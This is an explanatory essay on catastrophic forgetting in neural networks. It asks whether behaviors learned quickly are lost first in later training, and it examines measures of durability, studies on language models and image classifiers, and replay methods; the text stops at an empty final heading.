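# Are quickly learned behaviors the first to be erased by later training?

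## What it means to learn quickly and to forget

Training a neural network on something new can make it lose what it has already learned. Language models are especially prone to this because developers train them in several stages and users often add more. A model learns some behaviors in a handful of training steps and others only after thousands. The quickly learned behaviors might also be the first to disappear, but that depends a good deal on what "quickly" and "disappear" mean.

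### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a label. The numbers that govern the calculation are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to bring down a single figure, the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the ones the trainer wanted. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

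$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

The learning rate scales the size of each weight update. Suppose a toy network has one weight $w$, a loss of $(w-3)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. If $w$ starts at 0, the gradient is $2(w-3) = -6$, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.6. Each later step also covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, where the loss is zero.

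Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in general text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, worked with saved copies of an open model called OLMo, the latest of which had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. In post-training, the developer teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions, to reason or to behave safely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower dataset. Much post-training is fine-tuning by the developer, but customers and hobbyists also fine-tune models, and their datasets can be tiny by comparison. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, chose a dataset of 8,544 examples as a plausible next stage for a reasoning model. "Later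 training" here means any training that comes after a model has acquired the behavior in question and does not aim to teach it.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers and raises the probability of each next token in them. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to the model. The trainer adjusts these while the original weights stay fixed, and can merge them into the originals afterwards.

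### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose the toy weight has settled at 3, and training then begins on a second task whose loss is $(w+1)^2$. Each step moves the weight towards −1. After ten steps it is about −0.57, and the loss on the first task is 12.7, compared with 9 before any training. The second loss contains no term for the first task, so it does nothing to keep the weight near 3.

In a full-sized network, the same effect is called catastrophic forgetting. The network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains it the same way, as training on the new task moving the parameters away from values that suited the old one. Unlike the toy, where no single value of $w$ suits both tasks, a real network has many weights and can often accommodate both. The same network that forgets when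 it trains on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. A common remedy, called replay, is to mix some earlier data into later training.

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that training a small network on new sums could quickly erase the ones it had already learned. Researchers in the 1980s expected some interference of this kind, but van de Ven and colleagues recall an early hope that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds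 of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another.

Both results suggested that the network forgets because it stores everything in one shared set of weights. Those shared weights also let it generalize from the examples it has seen to ones it has not.

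The apparent extent of the loss depends on the test. French also describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten. Relearning was often very quick, though later studies found deeper forgetting. A score of zero can therefore mean either suppression, in which the behavior disappears from the outputs but the internal features that support it remain, or erasure, in which those features disappear too.

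### Three meanings of "quickly learned"

In the strict sense, a behavior is quickly learned if it needed few training steps to reach a fixed level. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, measure something close to this learning speed for individual images. They train an image classifier for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and record after each epoch whether the network labels a given image correctly. The image's learning speed is the fraction of epochs with a correct label. An image that the network gets right from the tenth epoch onward scores 0.91, and one that it gets right only from the eightieth onward scores 0.21. The measure takes little extra compute because training already produces the classifications, but it mixes speed with steadiness, since an image that the network learns early and then keeps losing also gets a low score.

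People also call learning quick when a score rises by a large amount, called the gain, over a given amount of training. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught language models facts about concepts with invented names and tracked the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score a model assigns to a possible output before converting scores to probabilities. They measured learning as the logit after training minus the logit before. Chang and colleagues measured the gain from a single encounter. They inserted a passage about a fictional entity into the pretraining data and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer rose from just before the update to its peak within the next 50 steps.

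The size of a behavior's gain doesn't determine how fast it was learned. A behavior that rises from 90% to 95% in three steps is learned quickly but gains only five points, while one that rises from zero to 80% over ten thousand steps is learned slowly but gains 80 points.

Finally, a behavior may count as quickly learned because it took little data. Two well-known recipes for reasoning, s1 and LIMO, need at most a thousand worked solutions, which s1 repeats 5 times and LIMO 15 times. Sheikh's experiments show that the amount of data has little to do with the number of training steps. He trained copies of one language model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy went through 579 solutions about eight times each, and another went through 4,480 solutions once. Both took 140 steps. Neither copy gained much accuracy. The original model already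 solved 94.7% of the test problems when made to reason first, and both copies ended within a point of that. But training increased how often the model reasoned before answering without being made to, from 39% of answers to all of them.

### Three measures of durability

Durability is how well a behavior survives later training. It too has more than one measure, and the choice can decide the result.

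The simplest is points lost, the score before later training minus the score after it. Another is the share retained, for which Chang and colleagues give an exact definition:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{score now} - \text{score before learning}}{\text{peak score} - \text{score before learning}}$$

The share retained is 1 when the model has kept the whole gain and 0 when it is back where it began. A third measure is the number of later training steps before the score falls below a fixed level. Chang and colleagues also estimate a version of this. They plot the share retained against the logarithm of the number of training steps, find that it falls along a nearly straight line, and extend the line to zero to estimate how much further training would erase the gain completely.

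An invented example, adapted from the psychologist Loftus's *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (1985), shows how far the three can disagree. Training raises behavior A's score from 0 to 80 and behavior B's from 0 to 40. Later training then halves each score every 100 steps.

| Measure | A | B | More durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost after 100 steps | 40 | 20 | B |
| Share retained after 100 steps | 50% | 50% | Neither |
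| Steps until the score falls to 20 | 200 | 100 | A |

The rows differ only in their arithmetic. Loftus illustrated this with two lumps of radioactive material, one twice the weight of the other. The heavier lump loses more weight per day, but both decay by the same law, and after one half-life the heavier lump is identical to what the lighter one was at the start. He proposed measuring how long each takes to fall from the same starting level to the same lower level. By that measure, A and B take equally long.

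Psychologists have not settled whether to measure forgetting by the number of items lost or by the percentage lost. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, prefer the number, arguing that a percentage depends arbitrarily on the starting level. In their example, one group learns eight items and another learns four, and each then forgets two. Both groups lose the same number of items, but the second group's percentage loss is twice as large (50% against 25%).

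The disagreement also appears in real models. Sheikh taught a base model a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 with a limit on answer length, and then trained the resulting models for 60 steps on unrelated instructions. The copy trained repeatedly on a few hundred solutions fell from 37.9% to 26.6%, a loss of 11.3 points. The copy trained once on each of thousands of solutions fell from 66.3% to 50.8%, a loss of 15.5 points. Measured in points, the first copy looks slightly more durable, although the difference is within the margin of error. As a share of its starting score, however, the first copy lost 29.9% and the second 23.4%, which makes the second look more durable.

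The amount of forgetting a study finds also depends on the scale of the score. Loftus points out that scores on a memory test rise with the underlying memory, but not in proportion to it. Similarly, a model's logit for the correct answer can fall a long way while that answer remains its first choice. Researchers who measure logits would then report heavy forgetting, while those who measure accuracy would report none. For a behavior that must not drop below some minimum, such as refusing a dangerous request, the time measure is probably the closest to what a developer needs to know.

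### Two kinds of comparison

Studies of forgetting make two kinds of comparison that are easily confused. Some compare different things that a single model has learned. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) is an early example. It found that during ordinary training on a standard set of small photographs, a network forgot a sizeable portion of the examples at least once and never forgot others. The examples it forgot most often were those with unreliable labels. Hacohen and Tuytelaars likewise compare images within one network, and Yao and colleagues compare 500 concepts within one language model. In these studies, the training recipe is the same for every item, but the items differ in difficulty, in how typical they are, and in what else in the data resembles them.

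Other studies, including Sheikh's, use different recipes to teach several copies of a model the same behavior, then give all the copies the same later training. If the copies perform the behavior equally well beforehand, any gap between them afterward must come from the recipe or from chance.

A finding of one kind does not carry over to the other. If easy words stay in a pupil's memory longer than hard ones, we still don't know whether cramming works. Likewise, a model may retain the images it learned first because they were simple, but teaching a difficult behavior in fewer steps would not make that behavior simple. Most decisions about training concern the recipe, so the comparison between copies is more direct evidence for them.

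### Two opposed expectations

What a model learns easily might also be easily lost. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues report that the concept logits that rose most in training also tended to fall most when training moved on to other data. Alternatively, what a model learns first might be the least likely to be forgotten. Hacohen and Tuytelaars report that a network seldom forgot the images it learned earliest. Loftus cites a similar idea from psychology, Jost's 1897 proposal that if two memories are equally strong now, the older one will fade more slowly.

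The two findings may not contradict each other. The first concerns gain and is measured in logits, while the second concerns learning speed and is based on the number of labels that remain correct. Both compare items within one model, so they don't show what happens when a developer teaches one behavior by a faster method.

The question matters in practice because safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, usually comes late and is short compared with pretraining. Other training often follows, such as adapting the model to legal or medical text, and it can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. If quickly learned behaviors are the first to be erased, a developer whose model refuses reliably after a brief run has reason to doubt the result and look for a slower or more varied way of teaching it. If what is learned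 early is the most secure, quick learning is a good sign, and it may be better to introduce the behavior sooner. The developer cannot find out which is true by testing the model as soon as safety training ends. Sheikh makes the same point about reasoning, noting that a score measured right after training does not show how much will survive the next stage.

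## Why larger gains appear to bring larger losses

Yao and colleagues provide the main evidence that language models lose most where they gained most. The correlation they found is real, but much of it may come from how they calculated gains and losses.

### Gains and losses on invented concepts

The experiment required facts that could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers started with 1,000 ordinary concepts, half concrete, like *dog*, and half abstract, like *love*, and collected simple facts about each from ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense relations. GPT-5 then invented a meaningless name for every concept, and these names replaced the real ones in facts such as "a dog can run." This produced 3,075 facts, each phrased in 30 ways.

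Four open models were used: GPT-2 Large, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each was trained on these sentences for ten epochs and then on unrelated biographies of fictional people. The test covered 1,586 facts about 500 of the concepts, in phrasings that did not appear in the training data. All four models are small, and the most detailed results come from GPT-2 Large, the smallest and oldest.

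Their score was the logit of the correct answer. A formula called softmax converts the logits of all the possible tokens into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 5 and 3, the first would have a probability of 88%. Logits of 105 and 103 would give the same 88%, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A logit has no natural zero and no upper limit, so it can keep rising even when the probability is already close to 100%.

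Write $s_0$ for a concept's average logit before learning, $s_1$ for the average after the concept training and $s_2$ for the average after the biographies. Then

$$\text{gain} = s_1 - s_0, \qquad \text{loss} = s_1 - s_2$$

Gains and losses both varied widely from concept to concept. Larger gains went with larger losses in the GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen models, and again when GPT-2 Large went through both training stages a second time.

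They also looked for a cause inside the network. For each concept, they scored the connections between the network's components by how much they contributed to the right answers. They then kept enough of the top-scoring connections for that part of the network, running alone, to preserve at least 70% of the full model's performance on the concept. The density of this part, which they call the concept circuit, is the share of possible connections it contains. In GPT-2 Large, density had a rank correlation of 0.447 with gain and 0.459 with loss, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the other three models, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.42, while circuits made of randomly chosen connections gave values near zero. Concepts whose circuits were dominated by a few hubs also tended to show larger gains and larger losses. The researchers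 suggest that such hubs help a model learn a concept strongly but are easier for later training to disturb.

### The same score on both sides

The score after learning, $s_1$, appears in both the gain and the loss. A concept with a high $s_1$ will tend to have a large gain, because it rose a long way, and a large loss, because it had a long way to fall. Expanding the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, shows how much this matters:

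$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_1-s_0,\ s_1-s_2) = \operatorname{Var}(s_1) - \operatorname{Cov}(s_1,s_2) - \operatorname{Cov}(s_0,s_1) + \operatorname{Cov}(s_0,s_2)$$

The first term is the variance of $s_1$, which is positive whenever the concepts' scores differ after learning. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the last three terms would be zero, but gain and loss would still have a correlation of 0.5. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for judging whether strongly learned concepts are fragile.

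In an invented example, four concepts all start at 2 and reach 10, 14, 18 and 22. The table shows three possible outcomes of later training, with each concept's loss in brackets.

| Score after learning | Gain | All fall to 3 | Each keeps half its gain | The strongest fall lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 (7) | 6 (4) | 8 (2) |
| 14 | 12 | 3 (11) | 8 (6) | 6 (8) |
| 18 | 16 | 3 (15) | 10 (8) | 4 (14) |
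| 22 | 20 | 3 (19) | 12 (10) | 2 (20) |

The correlation between gain and loss is exactly 1 in all three outcomes, so a developer could not tell them apart from the correlation alone. Strong learning made no difference in the end in the first outcome, still helped in the second, and did harm in the third.

The correlation still gives a little information. When all concepts start from the same score, it is positive only if a concept that scores one point higher after learning scores, on average, less than one point higher after later training. This is a much weaker claim than fragility. Testing whether strongly learned concepts end up worse off requires plotting $s_2$ against $s_1$ and checking whether the line slopes downward. The line is flat in the first outcome, rises in the second and falls in the third.

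Yao and colleagues report that the fifth of concepts with the largest gains averaged 21.27 after learning and then lost 20.95, leaving 0.32. A logit of 0.32 is hard to interpret by itself, but elsewhere in the paper, the same model had an accuracy of under 2% on a different set of facts with an average logit of 3.93. Biography training had evidently erased nearly everything these concepts had gained. If it did the same to the rest, the real data resemble the first outcome, in which concepts lose about as much as they gained. Comparable figures for the least strongly learned fifth would show whether it did, but the paper's breakdown covers only the top fifth.

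They argue that the relationship reflects something real about how models encode concepts, but their evidence doesn't rule out a correlation created by using $s_1$, the score after learning, to calculate both the gain and the loss. Within the top fifth, $s_1$ ranged from 18 to 24, so these concepts had not all hit a common ceiling. But a wide range also makes the variance of $s_1$ larger, and that variance produces the correlation. The pattern also remains when they replace logits with log probabilities. This corrects for training that pushes all of a model's logits up or down together, but the gain and the loss still share their middle score. Repeating the calculation on more models doesn't help either, since every repetition contains the same subtraction.

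Measurement error strengthens the apparent link between gains and losses. The test set has about three facts per concept, each in a single phrasing. If those phrasings happen to be easy for the model just after the first stage, $s_1$ is too high, which exaggerates both the gain and the loss.

Losses in the top fifth ranged from 14 to 26. A concept that lost 26 had started at 24 or below, so it ended at −2 or below, while one that lost 14 had started at 18 or above, so it ended at 4 or above. Concepts that the model had learned about equally well therefore ended at quite different levels after the same later training. A theory of durability should explain these differences, and the size of the gain probably won't explain them.

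### What the circuits predict

The circuit results are open to the same doubt. Density correlates almost equally with gain and loss, as it would if it only tracked $s_1$. A better test is whether circuits help to prevent forgetting, which Yao and colleagues also tried. They taught GPT-2 Large a set of recent real-world facts, then trained it on the biographies while replaying some of the earlier examples. They chose which examples to replay in three ways: at random, by largest gradient, and by picking the concepts with the densest circuits, which they call circuit-aware replay. Without replay, accuracy on the facts ended at 1.9%.

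| Replay ratio | Random choice | Largest gradients | Densest circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8% | 15.2% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 42.0% | 51.6% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 86.5% |

Choosing what to replay by density works best in every comparison, and its advantage is largest when the replay budget is small. Setup takes 83 minutes on one GPU, compared with 11 for the gradient method, but it only has to be done once. This result is useful in practice and harder to dismiss than the correlations.

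It is not clear why selecting concepts by density works, though. The paper attributes the weaker results of gradient replay to its picking facts the model has barely learned, which leaves little to protect. By the same reasoning, density may do well because it picks the facts the model learned best. The comparison omits the obvious control, ranking concepts by $s_1$ itself, which requires no circuits. The size of the benefit is also puzzling. If a ratio of 1% means replaying 1% of the concepts, as the description of the method suggests, those concepts could themselves add at most one percentage point to overall accuracy. Most of the improvement must then have come from concepts the model never revisited. Replaying dense concepts might help the model retain the others, whether or not dense concepts are unusually fragile.

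Accuracy also fell on multiple-choice questions about the same facts, from 92.2% to 40.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The authors ranked the concepts by how unevenly influence was spread across the components of their circuits, since uneven influence is a sign of hubs, and split them into fifths. The loss of correct answers shrank steadily from 67.6% in the first fifth to 50.9% in the last. The authors don't state whether the first fifth has the highest or the lowest values. If the fifths run from low to high, as is usual, the circuits most dominated by hubs lost the smallest share of correct answers, which is the opposite of the logit result.

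Such a reversal is quite possible, since a correct answer that starts far ahead of the alternatives can lose much of its lead and still rank first. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) makes a similar point about people, whose percentage of items recalled depends on how their memories' strengths are spread around the threshold for recall, as well as on how fast each memory fades.

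None of these experiments compares fast learning with slow, because every concept was trained for the same ten epochs. Another experiment shows that concepts can be learned at different speeds and still end with similar gains. Each concept was trained alongside the 100 concepts most similar to it, the 100 least similar, or 100 in between. In GPT-2 Large, training with similar concepts did lasting harm. The average probability of the correct answer ended at 57.5%, against 75.9% with dissimilar concepts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the final figures were almost the same, at 85.1% and 86.7%. When LLaMA was tracked through training on a harder test, the gap appeared early, peaked midway and then narrowed. Training with similar concepts had mainly slowed its learning, which would not show up in a study that measures only gains.

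### The same dispute in human memory

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Until the 1950s, they generally believed that people who learn quickly also remember more. In 1954, Benton Underwood objected that the studies behind this belief had not properly equated how well fast and slow learners knew the material at the start. After the same number of trials, a fast learner knows more. Stopping everyone at the same score helps, but fast learners improve more per trial and may finish above it. Underwood devised his own way of equating the two groups and found no difference in how much they forgot over 24 hours. He returned to the problem in a 1964 paper on the degree of learning and the measurement of forgetting.

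Sandvik (2013), in *The Interaction of Learning Speed and Memory Interference*, reports that several studies supported Underwood's view, but some later ones found that fast learners retain more even from an equal start. In one of these, Kyllonen and Tirre (1988) had 685 people memorize pairs of names and numbers. Each pair left the list once the person had learned it, so that nobody overpracticed the easy ones. The participants then learned the same names with the numbers shuffled, and afterward tried to recall the original pairs. Faster learning predicted better recall. Sandvik concludes that fast learners retain more than slow learners or about as much, and that little evidence supports the reverse.

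Two findings qualify this explanation. Sandvik's own experiments, in which people memorized Chinese characters, suggest that fast learning suffers more when the characters resemble one another. The evidence is thin, with 43 participants in all and an inconclusive first experiment. In a 1992 study by Wang and Thomas, also on Chinese characters, people who used a memory trick recalled more than rote learners when tested immediately, but less when tested two days later. Starting higher can explain why the memory-trick group fell further but not why it ended up lower, so the shared-score problem does not account for this result. The study also compared teaching methods rather than items.

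A related argument concerned how well people had learned something rather than how quickly. In 1983 Slamecka and McElree had people learn verbal material to one of two levels and tested them over as many as five days. Both groups lost about the same number of items, so Slamecka and McElree concluded that forgetting does not depend on the degree of learning. Loftus objected in 1985 and applied his time measure to 1929 data on people who had kept practicing a list after mastering it. Those who did 50% more trials than they needed took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05, while those who did twice as many as they needed took 4.1 days. He found the same slower forgetting in four other sets of data, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own. His comparison gives the same result if the scores are rescaled without changing their order, whereas a comparison of items lost can change.

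Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, showed that the two sides were measuring different properties of the same curves and calling both the "rate of forgetting." Depending on which property is measured, a single pair of curves can make strong learning seem to speed up forgetting, slow it down or make no difference, as with behaviors A and B in the earlier table. Wixted therefore saw no contradiction between the two sides' findings.

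Slamecka and McElree's result also shows that the shared score need not produce a positive correlation. They counted points lost, as Yao and colleagues do, and the better-learned material lost no more than the rest. The full difference between the earlier scores therefore remained in the later ones, so $\operatorname{Cov}(s_1,s_2)$ cancels the variance of $s_1$. However, the human participants scored well above the bottom of the scale, while the best-learned concepts in GPT-2 Large had almost none of their score left.

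### Why the moment of measurement matters

Most forgetting happens early, so how far scores appear to have fallen depends on when they are measured. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it learned a series of text tasks one after another. The loss on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps on a new task, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. If we add up their figures, about 70% of the increase over 300 steps came in the first 120. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) describes a similar curve for a model with 2.7 billion weights, whose memory of a particular batch of text declined toward a baseline.

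Some of this slowing may come from measuring time in training steps. A model's weights usually move most when it starts a new task and less later, so 60 early steps change the weights more than 60 late ones. Feng and colleagues therefore measure time by the total distance the weights have moved. When they scheduled replay by this distance, the final average score across tasks was 42.5, compared with 41.3 when they scheduled it by steps. Measurements of human forgetting may need a similar correction. *Forgetting dynamics for items of different categories* (2023) reports that people's forgetting curves depended on how many further items they had seen, not on how much time had passed.

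The time at which losses are measured can reverse a comparison. Suppose concept A has gained 20 points and loses half of what remains every 100 steps, while concept B has gained 10 points and loses half of what remains every 25 steps. B is more fragile. After 25 steps, B has lost 5 points and A about 3, so B correctly looks more fragile. After 400 steps, B has lost almost all of its 10 points and A nearly 19, so A looks more fragile. The longer the later training runs, the more closely each loss matches the original gain, until the comparison contains no information about durability. A test after a full second stage of training, like the one on the biographies, runs this risk.

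The timing of a test also determines what kind of forgetting it can detect. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that outputs can change long before the internal features behind them do.

### A fair test

The experiment on invented concepts could be changed to meet most of the requirements for a fair test. The researcher would measure learning speed directly by recording the step at which each concept first reaches a fixed score, then compare quickly and slowly learned concepts that are at the same level when training on the biographies begins. A difference in $s_1$ would then not explain any difference in $s_2$.

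Training quick and slow concepts to the same level is difficult. If all the concepts train for ten epochs, the quick ones reach the target early and get extra practice. If each concept is dropped from training when it reaches the target, the quick ones may start to fade while the others continue. Rivera-Lares and colleagues warn of this problem in people, for whom matching initial learning can require longer exposure and so produce memories of different ages. With a model, the slow concepts can simply start training earlier so that all the concepts reach the target at the same step.

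The researcher should use one set of phrasings to match the concepts and another to measure what they lose, so that a score that is high by chance during matching doesn't also inflate the measured loss. Tests should begin within the first few dozen steps of later training, well before the scores reach the bottom, and continue at short intervals. Wixted thought that even four test times were probably too few to establish the shape of a forgetting curve. Saving extra copies of a model during training is easier than testing people more often. With enough copies, the researcher can measure how long each concept's score takes to fall from one fixed level to another, either in training steps or in how far the weights have moved.

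Even then, quickly learned concepts may differ from slowly learned ones in other ways, such as having fewer close neighbors in the data. To rule out these differences as an explanation, researchers would need to compare copies of one model that learn the same concept at different speeds but score the same on it when the later training begins.

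## Examples learned first are usually forgotten last

The best evidence that quick learning can last comes from image classifiers. When a network learns one set of photographs and then trains on another, the photographs it still recognizes from the first set are mostly the ones it learned earliest. Language models show the same pattern, but more weakly.

### From forgotten images to forgotten tasks

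A network can forget examples even while it is still training on the same dataset. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted "forgetting events", in which a network labels a training image correctly and later mislabels it. The images that were never forgotten were largely the same across training runs that started from different random weights, and they tended to be the same across network designs too. How easily a network forgets an image therefore seems to depend mostly on the image and the rest of the data, and less on chance.

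Hacohen and Tuytelaars looked for a similar pattern when the task changes. Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into 50 old classes and 50 new ones. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the old classes for 100 epochs and then on the new classes for another 100, with no replay. At test time, they limited the networks' choices to the 50 classes in the half that each image came from, but accuracy on the old classes still fell sharply after the switch. The networks still classified most of the quickly learned images correctly, but often got the slowly learned ones wrong as soon as the new training began.

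To measure this, they counted an image as remembered if a network labeled it correctly both just before the switch and at the end. They grouped the test images by the percentage of the ten networks that remembered them and averaged the learning speeds within each group. The correlation between that percentage and the average learning speed was 0.995.

We can infer little from that figure about how well learning speed predicts whether a particular image will be remembered. The correlation uses the average learning speed of each group of images, and ten networks allow at most eleven groups. If the images that half of the networks remembered have learning speeds from 0.3 to 0.9, with an average of 0.6, only the 0.6 enters the correlation. A value of 0.995 means that the group averages lie close to a straight line, but the learning speeds in different groups could still overlap a great deal.

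Part of the correlation also comes from how "remembered" is defined. An image that a network never labels correctly has a learning speed of zero and cannot count as remembered, although the network had nothing to forget. Suppose a network correctly labels 40 of 100 slow images before the switch and 30 of those 40 at the end. By this definition it remembered 30% of the slow images, but it retained 75% of those it had learned. Hacohen and Tuytelaars's epoch-by-epoch plots of every image do show slow images turning from right to wrong at the switch. The forgetting is real, but it probably depends less strongly on learning speed than the correlation suggests.

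### How widely the pattern holds

The pattern appeared again in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and in part of TinyImageNet, a more varied collection. It also appeared in two smaller versions of ResNet-18, one with half its width and depth and the other with a quarter. The 2024 version of the paper calls the pattern robust to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, but it reports no runs with a different learning rate or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), and all three networks share one basic design.

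A serious weakness is that the experiments didn't test the effect of the learning rate. The rate started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve to below 0.01 by epoch 80, so the network learned any image it first got right that late through small adjustments. If the schedule restarted for the new classes, as the description implies, the rate jumped back to 0.1, and a few large steps could have undone those adjustments. Images learned late might therefore be forgotten sooner partly because the learning rate was low when the network learned them. Repeating the experiment with a constant rate would show how much the schedule contributes.

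### Why networks learn simple examples first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Suppose most photographs of ships in a training set show blue water. The gradient for a batch combines the contributions of all its examples, so many photographs move the weights toward using blue water to recognize ships. A photograph of a ship in dry dock requires some other detail, and the weights move toward using that detail only when the photograph is in the batch. The network soon classifies the typical ships correctly but takes much longer to learn the one in dry dock.

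Other kinds of classifier may not learn examples in the same order as neural networks. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that neural networks of different designs learn the images in a collection in much the same order. That order correlated only weakly with the order for AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. An image that neural networks find easy is therefore not simply a typical image that any classifier would learn first.

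Hacohen and Tuytelaars describe their result as simplicity bias in reverse, because the network forgets complex examples first. One possible reason is that training repeatedly reinforces a pattern shared by thousands of ship photographs, so the network may represent it strongly enough to survive some damage. Recognizing the ship in dry dock depends on details that no other example in the data reinforces.

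### Choosing what to replay

If learning speed predicts forgetting, a trainer can use it to decide which old examples to replay. The conference version of the work, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, calls this Speed-Based Sampling, while the 2024 version called it Goldilocks. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on the old task and measure each training image's learning speed.
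2. Sort the images by speed.
3. Discard a chosen percentage of the fastest images and a chosen percentage of the slowest.
4. Draw images at random from the rest to fill the replay buffer, a store of fixed size.
5. During training on the new task, alternate batches of new images with batches from the buffer.

The method keeps images learned at a middling speed because replay helps them most. The network will probably retain the fastest-learned images without replay and lose the slowest even with it. Experiments with buffers of different sizes fit this reasoning. Networks with a large buffer remembered most of what networks with a small one did, plus some more slowly learned images. A small buffer also works better when it favors quickly learned images, while a large one has room for slower ones. This may partly explain why Yao and colleagues did so well by replaying a very small share of facts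 with dense circuits, if those were the facts their model had learned best.

The trainer still has to choose the two percentages in step 3 before the new task's data are available. Hacohen and Tuytelaars propose testing them on a substitute task, in which they rotate the old images by multiples of 90 degrees, train the network to identify the rotation, and see which percentages best preserve performance on the original task. The substitute works because much the same percentages did well whether the later training used new classes, rotated images, or photographs with random labels.

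The next table compares Speed-Based Sampling with a randomly filled buffer. It shows the average accuracy over old and new classes for ten networks, with buffer size given as a share of the old data.

| Collection and buffer size | Random choice | Speed-Based Sampling | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4% | 87.67% | 88.99% | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 95.03% | 96.03% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 4% | 69.03% | 71.53% | 2.50 |
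| CIFAR-100, 40% | 79.24% | 80.62% | 1.38 |

On CIFAR-10 the standard errors are 0.1 points or less, so the small improvement is clear. On CIFAR-100 they range from 1.1 to 8.9 points, and the largest improvement in the table also has the largest errors. Hacohen and Tuytelaars also added the method to eight existing continual learning algorithms and report that it helped all of them.

Speed-Based Sampling cannot be used on data that a network trains on only once, because it needs a record of training over many epochs. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text a few times at most, so a developer would need another way to estimate which parts a model learned quickly.

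### Slow for different reasons

A network may learn an example slowly because the example is unusual or because its label is wrong. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, showed that these two kinds of example differ greatly in how soon the network forgets them. They split a dataset randomly into two halves, trained a network on one half and then fine-tuned it on the other. For each example in the first half, they recorded the "second-split forgetting time", which is the epoch of fine-tuning after which the network got the example wrong, if there was one.

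| Kind of example | Learning | Forgetting during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Fast | Slow |
| Rare but correctly labeled | Slow | Slow |
| Mislabeled | Slow | Fast |

The network learned both rare and mislabeled examples slowly, so measures taken while it learned the original half could not reliably distinguish them. Forgetting time identified the mislabeled examples but barely separated rare from common ones. At high learning rates, forgetting time gave similar results across network designs, optimizers and random starting points. Trainers can also use it to find wrong labels and remove them.

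To learn a photograph of a cat labeled "dog," the network has to memorize an exception to the pattern it learns from other cats. The other half of the data contains many correctly labeled cats, and training on them weakens that exception. A correctly labeled photograph of an unusual breed takes just as long to learn because few other images support it, but few images in the other half contradict it. How long the network remembers an example therefore depends partly on whether later data contradict it, which can't be determined from how quickly the network learned it.

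This is the clearest evidence that slowly learned examples are not always easily forgotten. But it comes from an easy case, because both halves of the data contain the same classes, so fine-tuning on one half continues the task of the other. When Hacohen and Tuytelaars switched to classes the network had never seen, it did tend to forget the images it had learned slowly. A network may remember an unusual cat while it continues to learn about cats, then forget it when training moves on to trucks.

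For a language model, a rule that conflicts with its usual way of answering might be the counterpart of a wrong label. Such a rule could take as long to teach as an obscure fact. But if later training is full of ordinary answers that conflict with the rule and rarely involves the fact, the model will probably forget the rule sooner.

### A fainter pattern in language models

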